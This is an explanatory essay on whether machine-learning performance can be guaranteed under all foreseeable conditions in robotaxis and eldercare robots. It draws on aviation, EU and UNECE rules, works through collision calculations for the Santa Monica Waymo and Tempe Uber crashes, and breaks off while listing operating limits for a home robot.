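# Guaranteeing machine-learning performance under all foreseeable conditions in eldercare robots and urban robotaxis

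## The two machines and what a performance guarantee would mean

Safety rules often require a product to work properly, or to cause no avoidable harm, in every condition that its maker could reasonably foresee. Engineers know roughly how to meet that demand for a kettle or a crane, but it is much harder to meet for a product that depends on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Two such machines are already in use among the public. A robotaxi carries paying passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. An eldercare robot monitors an older person or helps them physically, for example by fetching things, lifting them or dressing them, at home or in a care home. Robotaxis are now a large commercial service, while eldercare robots are a varied group of products and prototypes, and guaranteeing performance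 raises somewhat different problems for each.

### How a robotaxi drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving of a vehicle within stated limits. The ADS of Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American robotaxi service, shows how the parts work together.

The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras pick up signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar gives distance and speed even in rain or fog. Waymo says a Jaguar in its fleet has 29 cameras. Before opening a new area, the company prepares a detailed map of lane markers, kerbs, signs and crossings, and the car's software finds its position by matching live sensor data to that map. Perception then turns the raw data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist or a traffic cone. Prediction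 gives each moving object several possible paths. Planning selects a trajectory, meaning a lane, a speed and a line to steer. Control converts the trajectory into braking, acceleration and steering angle.

Perception, prediction and planning all rest on learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned components. A "sensor fusion encoder" merges camera, lidar and radar data fast enough for quick reactions. A vision-language model, trained on both images and text, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the car could drive past based on geometry alone, but the vision-language model can supply a signal to turn round instead. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to produce predictions and candidate trajectories. Control can use conventional algorithms instead of learned ones,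 as Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) point out in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*.

Before the car acts on a trajectory, a separate validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law and blocks it if it risks a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based" too, so the check is itself partly subject to the difficulty of guaranteeing machine-learning performance. The conventionally engineered safeguards are at a lower level: duplicate brakes, steering motors and power supplies, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

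Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) by the end of June 2026. In November a company spokesperson said the service provided over half a million trips a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

### Eldercare robots in late 2026

No eldercare robot has a comparable record. The most familiar kind is the companion robot. Some are tabletop devices such as ElliQ, which swivels and talks with its owner, and others walk. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots at a Shenzhen nursing home that recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess with residents. The article, from the state-run *Global Times*, has a promotional tone, so it is better evidence that the robots are in use there than that they work well.

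Fall monitors are also established products. A sensor on the wrist, wall or ceiling detects a fall and calls for help. Most of them do not move, so they are robots only in a loose sense, but many depend on a learned classifier. If the classifier misses a fall, the person may be left on the floor without help.

Mobile arms that fetch things are only now leaving the laboratory. The Shenzhen home has a wheeled one that delivers items to residents' rooms, folds clothes and tidies tables. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a visit to Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in Durham, New Hampshire, who could not find enough human help. Both are 59, so not old by most definitions, but they have the needs these robots are meant to meet. Brian has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda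 looks after him from a motorised wheelchair. Their robot, which they call Robbie, is a Stretch 4, a wheeled pole with a telescoping gripper that sells for nearly $30,000. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it in their flat with money from the National Institute on Aging, so the couple's daily use is also research.

Several times a day Robbie rolls out and prompts Brian to exercise, eat, drink or take medicine. It combines its own cameras with sensors around the home to work out who is in which room, and it starts prompting Brian about washing only after he has gone into the bathroom. A Stretch 4 can also fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. Most of the work that O'Brien describes is speaking at the right moment, but the couple relies on Robbie a great deal. Brenda used to be afraid of leaving Brian for long and now goes out for groceries or a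 game of mahjong: "Robbie's gonna take care of him." A schedule of reminders falls far short of supporting that claim, but a careful maker could foresee that a tired carer would come to make it.

Robots that lift people are the furthest from ordinary use. Carers use the word "transfer" for moving a person from one support to another, such as from bed to wheelchair. Care homes have motorised hoists for this, but a carer fits the sling and works the controls, and the hoist needs no machine learning. Machines that would do the handling themselves, such as the Japanese humanoid AIREC, are still being developed in laboratories. O'Brien reports that humanoids in general are far from useful in most homes and could injure a frail person just by falling over.

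### What a brake has and a learned function lacks

A guarantee for a brake rests on a written requirement, known physics and measured failure rates. The requirement might be that the car must stop from a given speed within a set distance on a dry road. A car at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, and engineers can calculate from friction, pressure and heat whether a given disc and pad will deliver the necessary *a*. The maker measures failure rates by running many brakes on test rigs until they break. A lift cable is similar. It has a rated load, it is made of steel of known strength with a generous safety margin, and it wears in ways that an inspector can see.

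Because the causes of failure are few and physical, engineers can combine failure rates. Suppose that one braking circuit fails once in 100,000 hours and that an independent backup fails just as rarely. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. A fault common to both circuits would make this calculation invalid, because the failures would no longer be independent. The robotaxi has duplicate brakes for this reason, so the hard part is whether the software will apply them at the right moment.

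Kuwajima and colleagues, who work for the Japanese car-parts maker Denso, argue that a machine-learned function such as pedestrian detection has neither a requirements specification nor a design specification. In ordinary practice, a team collects many labelled images, trains the model on some and tests it on the rest. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so the test images stand in for the requirement. Because the training and test images come from the same collection, a good score shows that the model does well on that collection. The team either doesn't know how the collection relates to the street or assumes that the two are alike. The design specification is missing because the parameters of a neural network come out of training, and there are far too many for anyone to set by hand. A bridge designer, by contrast, can explain why a girder is as thick as it is. Kuwajima and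 colleagues call this limitation "essential and unavoidable", though they think that careful design of the training data can partly make up for it.

Failure rates can still be measured, and they are sobering. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The comparison is a little unfair, since a detector looks at the same pedestrian many times and one bad frame need not cause a crash. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, and repetition also gives the machine more chances to fail. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day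 if it makes 10,000 movements a day.

### Three kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A **proof** shows that the machine never does *Y* under any condition in a stated set *X*. An engineer might prove that a robot's gripper can never exceed a certain force because its motor cannot produce more, or that a car that keeps a certain distance can always stop without hitting the car in front. The proof holds only if its assumptions do, so it gives no protection outside *X* or when the sensors miss a person on the road.

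A **statistical bound** allows for some failures but limits their rate, for example "with 95% confidence, the robot drops fewer than one cup in a thousand". Waymo's comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers are claims of this type. The robot's bound holds only if future cups, hands and kitchens come from the same mix as those in the test.

An **argued judgement** is a conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, reached by a person or body that has reviewed the proofs, the test results and the design. Another competent person could weigh the same evidence and disagree.

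Today's robotaxis operate on the basis of a judgement, supported by argument, that they are safe enough. Waymo writes that it releases a new version once its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk", but no instrument can measure whether a risk is unreasonable. In the same post, Waymo promises safety that is "proven, not just promised", though this is not mathematical proof. In its 2026 post, the company says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, which rules out checking all cases one by one. The judgement can still be good, but its quality depends on the evidence and on who makes it.

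### Two senses of "non-quantifiable"

The textbook formula for risk shows why neither proof nor statistics settles the matter. It adds up, over every condition *c* that the machine may meet, the probability of the condition times the harm that the machine's behaviour causes there:

R = Σ P(*c*) × H(*c*)

For both machines, part of each factor is missing.

To fill in H, someone has to specify which behaviour is correct. Some of this can be done in numbers, such as the gap to a cyclist or the force of a grip, but much of it cannot. If a police officer at the scene of a collision waves, the car should obey, unless the wave was for the driver behind. If a man with dementia refuses lunch, the robot could ask again in ten minutes, alert his wife or leave him alone, but at some point repeated prompting becomes harassment and silence becomes neglect. A designer can set a number of refusals, but no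 measurement will show that the number is correct. Correct behaviour therefore has no complete numerical definition, which is the first sense in which these systems are non-quantifiable. One substitute is Waymo's learned "Critic", which grades its cars on safety, compliance with the law and comfort. This is useful, but it relies on one learned function to grade another.

The other sense concerns P. Nobody knows the probabilities of the conditions that the machine will meet. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers at least write down their assumptions, and they offer an invented example with four conditions: fine days (40% of the data), fine nights (30%), rainy days (20%) and rainy nights (10%). The detector may mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle 10% of the time by day and 15% by night. If pedestrians turn up in the same proportions, the overall error rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 +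 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 15, or 12%. If snow, which the example leaves out, accounted for 2% of encounters and the detector mistook half the pedestrians in snow for vehicles, the overall rate would rise only to just under 13%. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the National Academies committee, stresses this difference between average and worst-case accuracy in Frueh's article. On a real street, the 2% would itself be a guess, and some conditions would be missing because nobody had thought of them.

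A robotaxi company can at least use its fleet's hundreds of millions of miles of driving to estimate the probabilities of common events. An eldercare robot in one flat records only one household, and its maker may learn little from that data about the flat next door.

Even a good performance estimate can become outdated because of **distribution shift**, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Flooded streets are a likely example for robotaxis. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 after some drove into flooded roads, the Miami Herald reports. The newspaper blames a software defect, which may not have involved training data, but driving data collected mostly in dry conditions contains few examples of deep water across a road. In eldercare, the user may change. A speech recogniser that can process someone's answers in spring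 may fail by winter because dementia has made the answers slower and less clear.

One remedy is to shorten the list of conditions. Pappas observes that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. The restricted domain is called the **operational design domain (ODD)**, meaning the stated places, weather, speeds, users and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves Waymo's ODD. A version from November 2025 added San Diego and Sacramento, according to a letter from Waymo to another state regulator. The limits can also tighten. In November 2026 the company stopped its Bay Area service ahead of a forecast storm (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026), and the same department barred its cars from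 freeways after they had entered work zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Robbie's nearest equivalent to an ODD is one flat, one main user and a care protocol on the wall, which O'Brien describes as a list of tasks, such as meal reminders and exercise instructions. An ODD would also have to cover the floor, the lighting and the visitors.

**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been taken. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van five metres ahead of a robotaxi doing 25 miles per hour. Even if the car brakes immediately and hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about nine metres to stop, so perfect perception at that moment would not prevent the collision. Driving more slowly past parked vans would reduce the risk but make journeys longer. The robot that holds out a water bottle also has a residual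 risk, because a person who has trouble swallowing may choke even if the robot keeps the bottle steady and the straw at the right angle.

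## What "all foreseeable conditions" means in law and standards

It is easy to foresee a child stepping out from behind a parked van when a robotaxi is too close to stop. A duty to avoid harm in "all foreseeable conditions" must therefore either require the car to pass the van more slowly or excuse the collision. Lawmakers and standards bodies have resolved this in different ways, often by adding or deleting a word or two.

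Read literally, "all foreseeable conditions" covers every condition anyone could name, even a meteorite hitting the motorway. Engineers usually mean every condition a careful maker would find by looking properly, which includes a child in the road but not the meteorite. A still narrower reading covers only those conditions in which someone could also have prevented the harm. Whether it includes the child depends on what a good driver would have done in the seconds before the collision.

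### Why aviation dropped "any foreseeable"

Until 2024, American aircraft law used wording close to "all foreseeable conditions". Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers the equipment and systems of large passenger aeroplanes, required essential equipment to perform its intended functions under "any foreseeable operating condition". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not enforce this literally. Volcanic ash is foreseeable and can stop a jet engine, but the FAA never made manufacturers show that an aeroplane could fly safely through ash clouds, because forecasters and air traffic controllers keep aeroplanes out of them. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), which proposed the rule change, gives the ash cloud as the reason for deleting "any foreseeable".

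The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced the current text, which took effect on 26 September 2024. Equipment whose malfunction would reduce safety must "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions". The FAA explained in the proposal that this means the normal operating envelope in the flight manual, the emergency procedures, the crew actions that designers anticipate, and the weather and other surroundings in which the equipment has to work. The manufacturer makes the case that its equipment complies, and the FAA accepts or rejects it. This is a careful-maker reading, and the flight manual serves much the same purpose as a robotaxi's ODD. When Waymo stops its service ahead of a storm, it treats the storm as an airline treats volcanic ash. The method helps less with the child behind the van, because no forecast warns the operator that the child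 is there.

The same rule also limits how often failures may happen. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not anticipated during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a given type. FAA guidance puts this at around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. George Pappas gave the same figure for what safety engineers would like from machine learning.

The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability requirement because so many different things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out how likely each scenario is. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also exempts jammed flight controls, because it considers numerical probabilities impractical for them. So even a regulator with excellent failure statistics faces conditions whose probability it cannot state, and it deals with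 them by prescribing the design.

### Misuse in European product law

European machinery law also starts from what a careful maker would foresee, but gives more attention to how people use the machine. A machine must not put anyone at risk under the conditions its maker foresees, and the maker must also take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". These words come from the Machinery Directive of 2006, which still applies in December 2026. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the directive on 20 January 2027 and keeps this wording almost unchanged.

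Suppose that the maker of Robbie, the Marquises' robot in New Hampshire, sold it in Europe with a manual stating that it does not replace supervision. Brenda Marquis's outings to play mahjong would then fall outside the instructions, though they are highly predictable. A warning alone would not be enough if the maker could do better, because the law requires makers first to remove or reduce a hazard by design, then to add protective measures, and only then to warn users about what remains. It is less certain that her absence counts as a machinery hazard, because this body of law developed around crushing, cutting and electric shock, and a robot that fails to notice a man on the bathroom floor causes none of these.

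The new regulation addresses learning. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that will arise after sale from the intended evolution of "self-evolving" behaviour, as far as the maker can foresee them when selling the machine. Where such behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess the machine before it goes on the market. For most other machinery, the maker may assess its own product, and the authorities or a court check the result only afterwards. Lawyers could dispute whether a neural network counts as self-evolving if the maker fixes its parameters before sale, and most of the learned models in today's robots may turn out not to count.

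Preventability also matters in machinery law, though less visibly. The safety requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a maker to fully meet the objectives of these requirements, the machine must come as close as possible.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of misuse covers interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. But Article 9 limits the duty to risks the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information, so it excludes foreseeable risks that none of these could reduce.

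These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in 2026, moved the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Whether the duties will bind a given care robot directly depends on which product law covers it. They largely do not cover road vehicles, because the EU governs automated cars through vehicle approval rules such as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

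### The cut-in calculation in UN Regulation 157

Vehicle regulators have gone furthest in defining preventability numerically. *UN Regulation No. 157*, negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping, a function that steers and brakes on motorways while the driver does something else. Under the version that entered into force on 4 January 2023, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision breaches this rule only if it is both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation is not meant for robotaxis, because the function may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, but the same test can be used for them.

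An appendix models a careful human driver, mostly from Japanese driving and simulator data. A collision counts as preventable if this driver would have avoided it. In the cut-in scenario, a slower car moves into the lane ahead. The driver starts to perceive a risk once that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its original lane. Perceiving the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and deceleration begins 0.75 seconds after that. The deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

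Take a car at 60 km/h and another that enters at a steady 40 km/h. The difference is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, and the gap closes in three stages:

- While the driver perceives and reacts, it shrinks by 5.56 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 6.4 m.
- While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 2.9 m, and the difference in speed falls to 3.28 m/s.
- Under full braking, it shrinks by 3.28² / (2 × 7.6) = 0.7 m before the speeds match.

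The total is 10.0 m. If the cars were closer than that when the driver began to perceive the risk, the collision counts as unpreventable. This boundary depends heavily on the human delays. Without the 0.4 seconds for risk perception, it would be 7.8 m, so a parameter taken from a driving simulator determines how every cut-in between 7.8 and 10 m is classified.

The regulation also sets a separate, stricter requirement for the machine. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, is more than *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. In the example, the formula gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. If the gap is 9 m when the sideways movement first becomes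 visible, and the wheel reaches the measuring point 0.72 seconds later, the gap has shrunk to 5 m. The machine must therefore avoid a collision that the model human could not.

The appendix includes a second model, in which the driver anticipates danger and brakes gently before it becomes acute. This driver can avoid some collisions that the first cannot from the same starting positions, so whether a collision counts as "unpreventable" depends on which driver model is used.

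### Regulation 185 and the competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in general, including robotaxis. UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations' official notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The Connected Automated Driving article was therefore wrong to predict that the regulation would enter into force about a month after adoption. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the regulation, expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

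A sister text serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval from an authority. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes a draft requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The requirement omits the words "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which at face value makes it stricter than Regulation 157. However, its strictness depends heavily on how "cause" is interpreted, and another provision requires the ADS to try to reduce the severity of a collision that it cannot avoid. Sidley points out that the draft has no quantitative performance requirements, so it has no equivalent of the 10 m boundary.

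Preventability soon came up again in the drafting of the guidance. The annex on reporting listed "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, an entry on a site that indexes the negotiating documents, summarises a proposal to delete the example on the grounds that the ADS does not cause every collision and some are unavoidable, such as when a road user suddenly appears in the way.

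The main benchmark for an ADS is "a competent and careful human driver". The system must be at least as safe as that driver and must not create unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same test, worded as "careful and competent". The average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or reading their messages.

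No one has specified how this driver behaves. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the driver as a "general concept", and the manufacturer explains how it has determined and applied that concept, taking national differences into account. The manufacturer may compare the ADS with a reference driver, such as a model of the Regulation 157 kind or a set of data on real drivers. It may instead define the behaviours that make up careful driving and show that the ADS has them, or combine the two approaches. The guidance presumes neither to be better. The manufacturer thus proposes its own benchmark, and the approval authority decides whether to accept it. A confident manufacturer and a weak authority could settle on a rather lenient benchmark.

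The negotiators chose this flexibility deliberately. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. However, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a British paper from September, which found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa.

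Participants in these meetings also discussed the limits of what is foreseeable. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the participants postponed the question. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so nobody disputed that a deer in the road is foreseeable. The argument was about which other animals the duty would cover. The UN rules on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, avoid the problem with vaguer wording, defining an ADS as capable of managing "all driving situations reasonably expected" within its ODD.

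The rules for learned functions are also unsettled. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the negotiators work out whether "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, need their own requirements. In its paper, Japan mentions that little of the model's reasoning is visible and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. The Netherlands presented a different idea, an "AI management system" through which regulators would check how a company handles its data, training and model changes instead of testing the AI product itself. Both the careful driver and end-to-end systems are on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

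### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo's published model of this kind, called NIEON, represents a driver who is never impaired and whose eyes are always on the conflict.

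The comparison is plausible within its limits. If both drivers brake at the 7.6 metres per second squared of the Regulation 157 model, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes 3.3 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2 m. A car at 17 miles per hour covers the 2.1 m difference in 0.28 seconds, so Waymo is in effect claiming that its car started to brake about that much sooner than an attentive person would have. The Regulation 157 driver, with a delay of 1.15 seconds, would have gone 8.7 m before braking and would very probably have hit the child at full speed, so under either model a human could not have prevented the collision.

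But in both calculations, the human driver enters the scene at 17 miles per hour. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. The agency's summary also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who often criticises the industry's safety claims, argued that a careful human driver would have slowed down before any child appeared.

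This objection matters because, by a simple calculation, about one mile per hour of approach speed separated "unpreventable" from "preventable" for the Waymo car. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, so its speed squared fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point at just under 16 miles per hour (√253 ≈ 15.9) would therefore have stopped before reaching the child. A human with the slower reactions of Waymo's model would have had to be driving at somewhere between 12 and 14 miles per hour to stop in time, depending on how long the Waymo car took to start braking. This calculation leaves out the fact that a slower car would also have arrived later, when the child was somewhere else, so it is not a reconstruction of the event.

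Waymo's figures are good evidence that its car reacted faster than an attentive person would have, but not that a competent and careful driver would have been doing 17 miles per hour past double-parked cars outside a school. Regulation 185 does not bind Waymo in California, but it would require the car's makers to address both points, because a driver's competence shows mostly in the reaction and care mostly in the speed. American regulators have no equivalent text, though NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027.

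### How fast may a hidden child run?

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated driving must contain. It covers common situations, such as following another car or driving past something that blocks the view. For each situation, it lists the behaviours for which the developer must assume a limit, such as how hard the car in front might brake, how quickly a neighbouring car might move sideways, or how fast a pedestrian might move. Under the standard, "foreseeable" means what a careful maker would foresee, but the maker, or a regulator who chooses to step in, sets the values of the limits.

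The speed assumed for a child can determine whether a robotaxi can avoid hitting them. Suppose a robotaxi passes an SUV with one metre between the SUV and the car's path, takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 7.6 m/s². At 17 miles per hour, it needs 5.3 metres to stop. A child who walks out at 1.4 m/s takes 0.71 seconds to reach the car's path, in which time the car would travel 5.4 metres without braking. The front of the car can therefore either stop short of the child or get past before the child arrives, though the child might still walk into its side. A child who runs out at 4 m/s reaches the car's path in 0.25 seconds, in which time the car travels only 1.9 metres. The car will then hit any child who appears between 1.9 and 5.3 metres ahead. To prevent this by reducing speed alone, the car would have to travel at less than 2 miles per hour.

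No city would tolerate robotaxis that passed every parked car at that speed, and no human drives that way. So somebody has to decide how fast a hidden child can "reasonably" be assumed to run, and the answer should differ between a school at drop-off time and an industrial estate at midnight. A developer can estimate children's running speeds from data, but choosing how many of the fastest runners to leave out means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

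### Care robots have no model carer

The standards for eldercare robots contain nothing like this. ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main safety standard for personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but excludes medical devices. ISO has since drafted a successor for service robots in general. The 2014 edition follows the usual practice for machinery, in which the maker lists hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduces them to an acceptable level.

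The standard does address wrong decisions by autonomous robots. These must not create an unacceptable risk, and the maker can either make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm that a wrong one can do. Limiting the harm works well for an arm that holds a water bottle, since a weak motor and a soft gripper will protect the user from many mistakes. It is not much use for a fall detector, whose worst mistake is to miss a fall. The standard gives no method suited to making the decisions of learned functions more reliable. It has no requirements for training data, no way to measure a classifier's error rate across different homes, and no rule on when a retrained model needs new tests.

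IEC 63310, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2025, deals more directly with the daily work of these robots. It gives functional performance criteria for robots that support older people in connected homes with tasks such as health monitoring, emergency alerts, contact with family, housework and mobility. The criteria cover what the finished robot can do, so a maker could meet them with a robot that performs well in a single test flat.

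Neither standard describes a competent and careful carer with whom to compare the robot, and no maker of care robots seems to have published such a model. Someone who topples from standing reaches the floor in about a second or less. A carer with the 1.15-second delay of the Regulation 157 driver would catch almost nobody, so nearly every fall would count as unpreventable, and a robot could let those falls happen without breaching its duty. Real carers prevent falls mainly by acting beforehand. They offer an arm, move the rug, and notice that a slipper is half off or that someone is unsteady after taking new tablets.

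A model carer would have to include such habits, which are much harder to collect data on than braking. Researchers can film thousands of drivers on public roads, but few families would agree to cameras in the bathroom, where many of the worst falls happen. Carers also vary more than drivers do. Many care homes require two people for a transfer with a hoist, while a wife at home does it alone because there is nobody else. If the benchmark is two trained carers, hardly any robot will meet it for years, but a fairly poor robot might match a tired wife at three in the morning. Manufacturers currently choose the benchmark, usually without writing it down. Unless a regulator steps in first, a judge may be the first outsider to examine that choice, after somebody has been hurt.

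## Setting the limits of operation and listing the conditions inside them

An operational design domain (ODD) rules out some foreseeable conditions before any testing begins. The maker must then find and list the remaining conditions and test the system under them, and finding them is usually the hardest part.

### Writing limits for a city service

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, groups the attributes of an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. These roughly mean the roads, the weather and light, and the traffic together with the vehicle's own speed. For each attribute, the ODD's author needs a measurable limit, a way to know when the car is approaching it, and an action to take when the car reaches it. "No heavy rain" lacks all three, so the author could instead write "No more than 10 mm of rain an hour at the nearest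 weather station; above that, finish current trips and accept no new ones."

For an imaginary robotaxi service, location is the easiest attribute to limit. The operator draws a boundary on the map and excludes some streets inside it, such as a lane shared with trams, and the route planner never uses them. The car constantly compares its position with the map, so it is unlikely to leave the permitted streets without detecting it. Speed is nearly as easy to limit, because the operator can exclude every road with a speed limit above 45 mph. For lighting, the operator might allow night driving only on roads with street lamps.

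Limits on road surface conditions are hard for a robotaxi to monitor. The operator can rule out driving on ice or through standing water, but black ice looks much like wet asphalt on camera, and a picture of a flooded underpass does not show how deep the water is. The car may not detect that it has crossed such a limit until it slides or floats, so the operator depends on a weather service or road crew for warning.

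A robotaxi operator cannot exclude other road users from the operational design domain (ODD). It can avoid the streets around a stadium on match days, but people cross between junctions everywhere in a city, so the ODD has to include them whether or not the software can handle them.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the limits Uber's self-driving unit set for its test cars in Tempe, Arizona. The unit restricted the cars to mapped routes, to speeds of up to 45 mph and to roads other than highways. It allowed them to operate in any light and in most weather, but not in heavy rain or snow. It set no limits concerning other road users. Software prevented anyone from engaging the system off the mapped routes, but the person in the driving seat had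 to judge whether the rain was too heavy.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Conditions were within every operating limit Uber had listed. The road was dry and lit, and the car was on a mapped route that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times.

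The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classed her as a vehicle, then as "other", meaning an unknown object. It switched between the two several times before classing her as a bicycle for about a second. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never joined them into a path across the road.

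The software did not place the woman fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². The software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. Uber expected the human operator to take over in such an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

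The car had enough time to stop. It was a little under 50 metres from the woman when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s³, but even with both caps, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs only about 42 metres to stop.

According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In its more detailed description, the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. The gap was therefore narrower than jaywalking in general and easier to overlook, because a test with an ordinary pedestrian crossing in the same place might have gone well.

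The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's track when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when a collision is unavoidable.

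### Writing limits for a flat

An ODD for a flat needs different entries. The limits below are invented examples for a mobile robot that fetches things and checks on one person.

| Attribute | Limit | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | No step above 10 mm, no loose rugs | The installer, on the first day |
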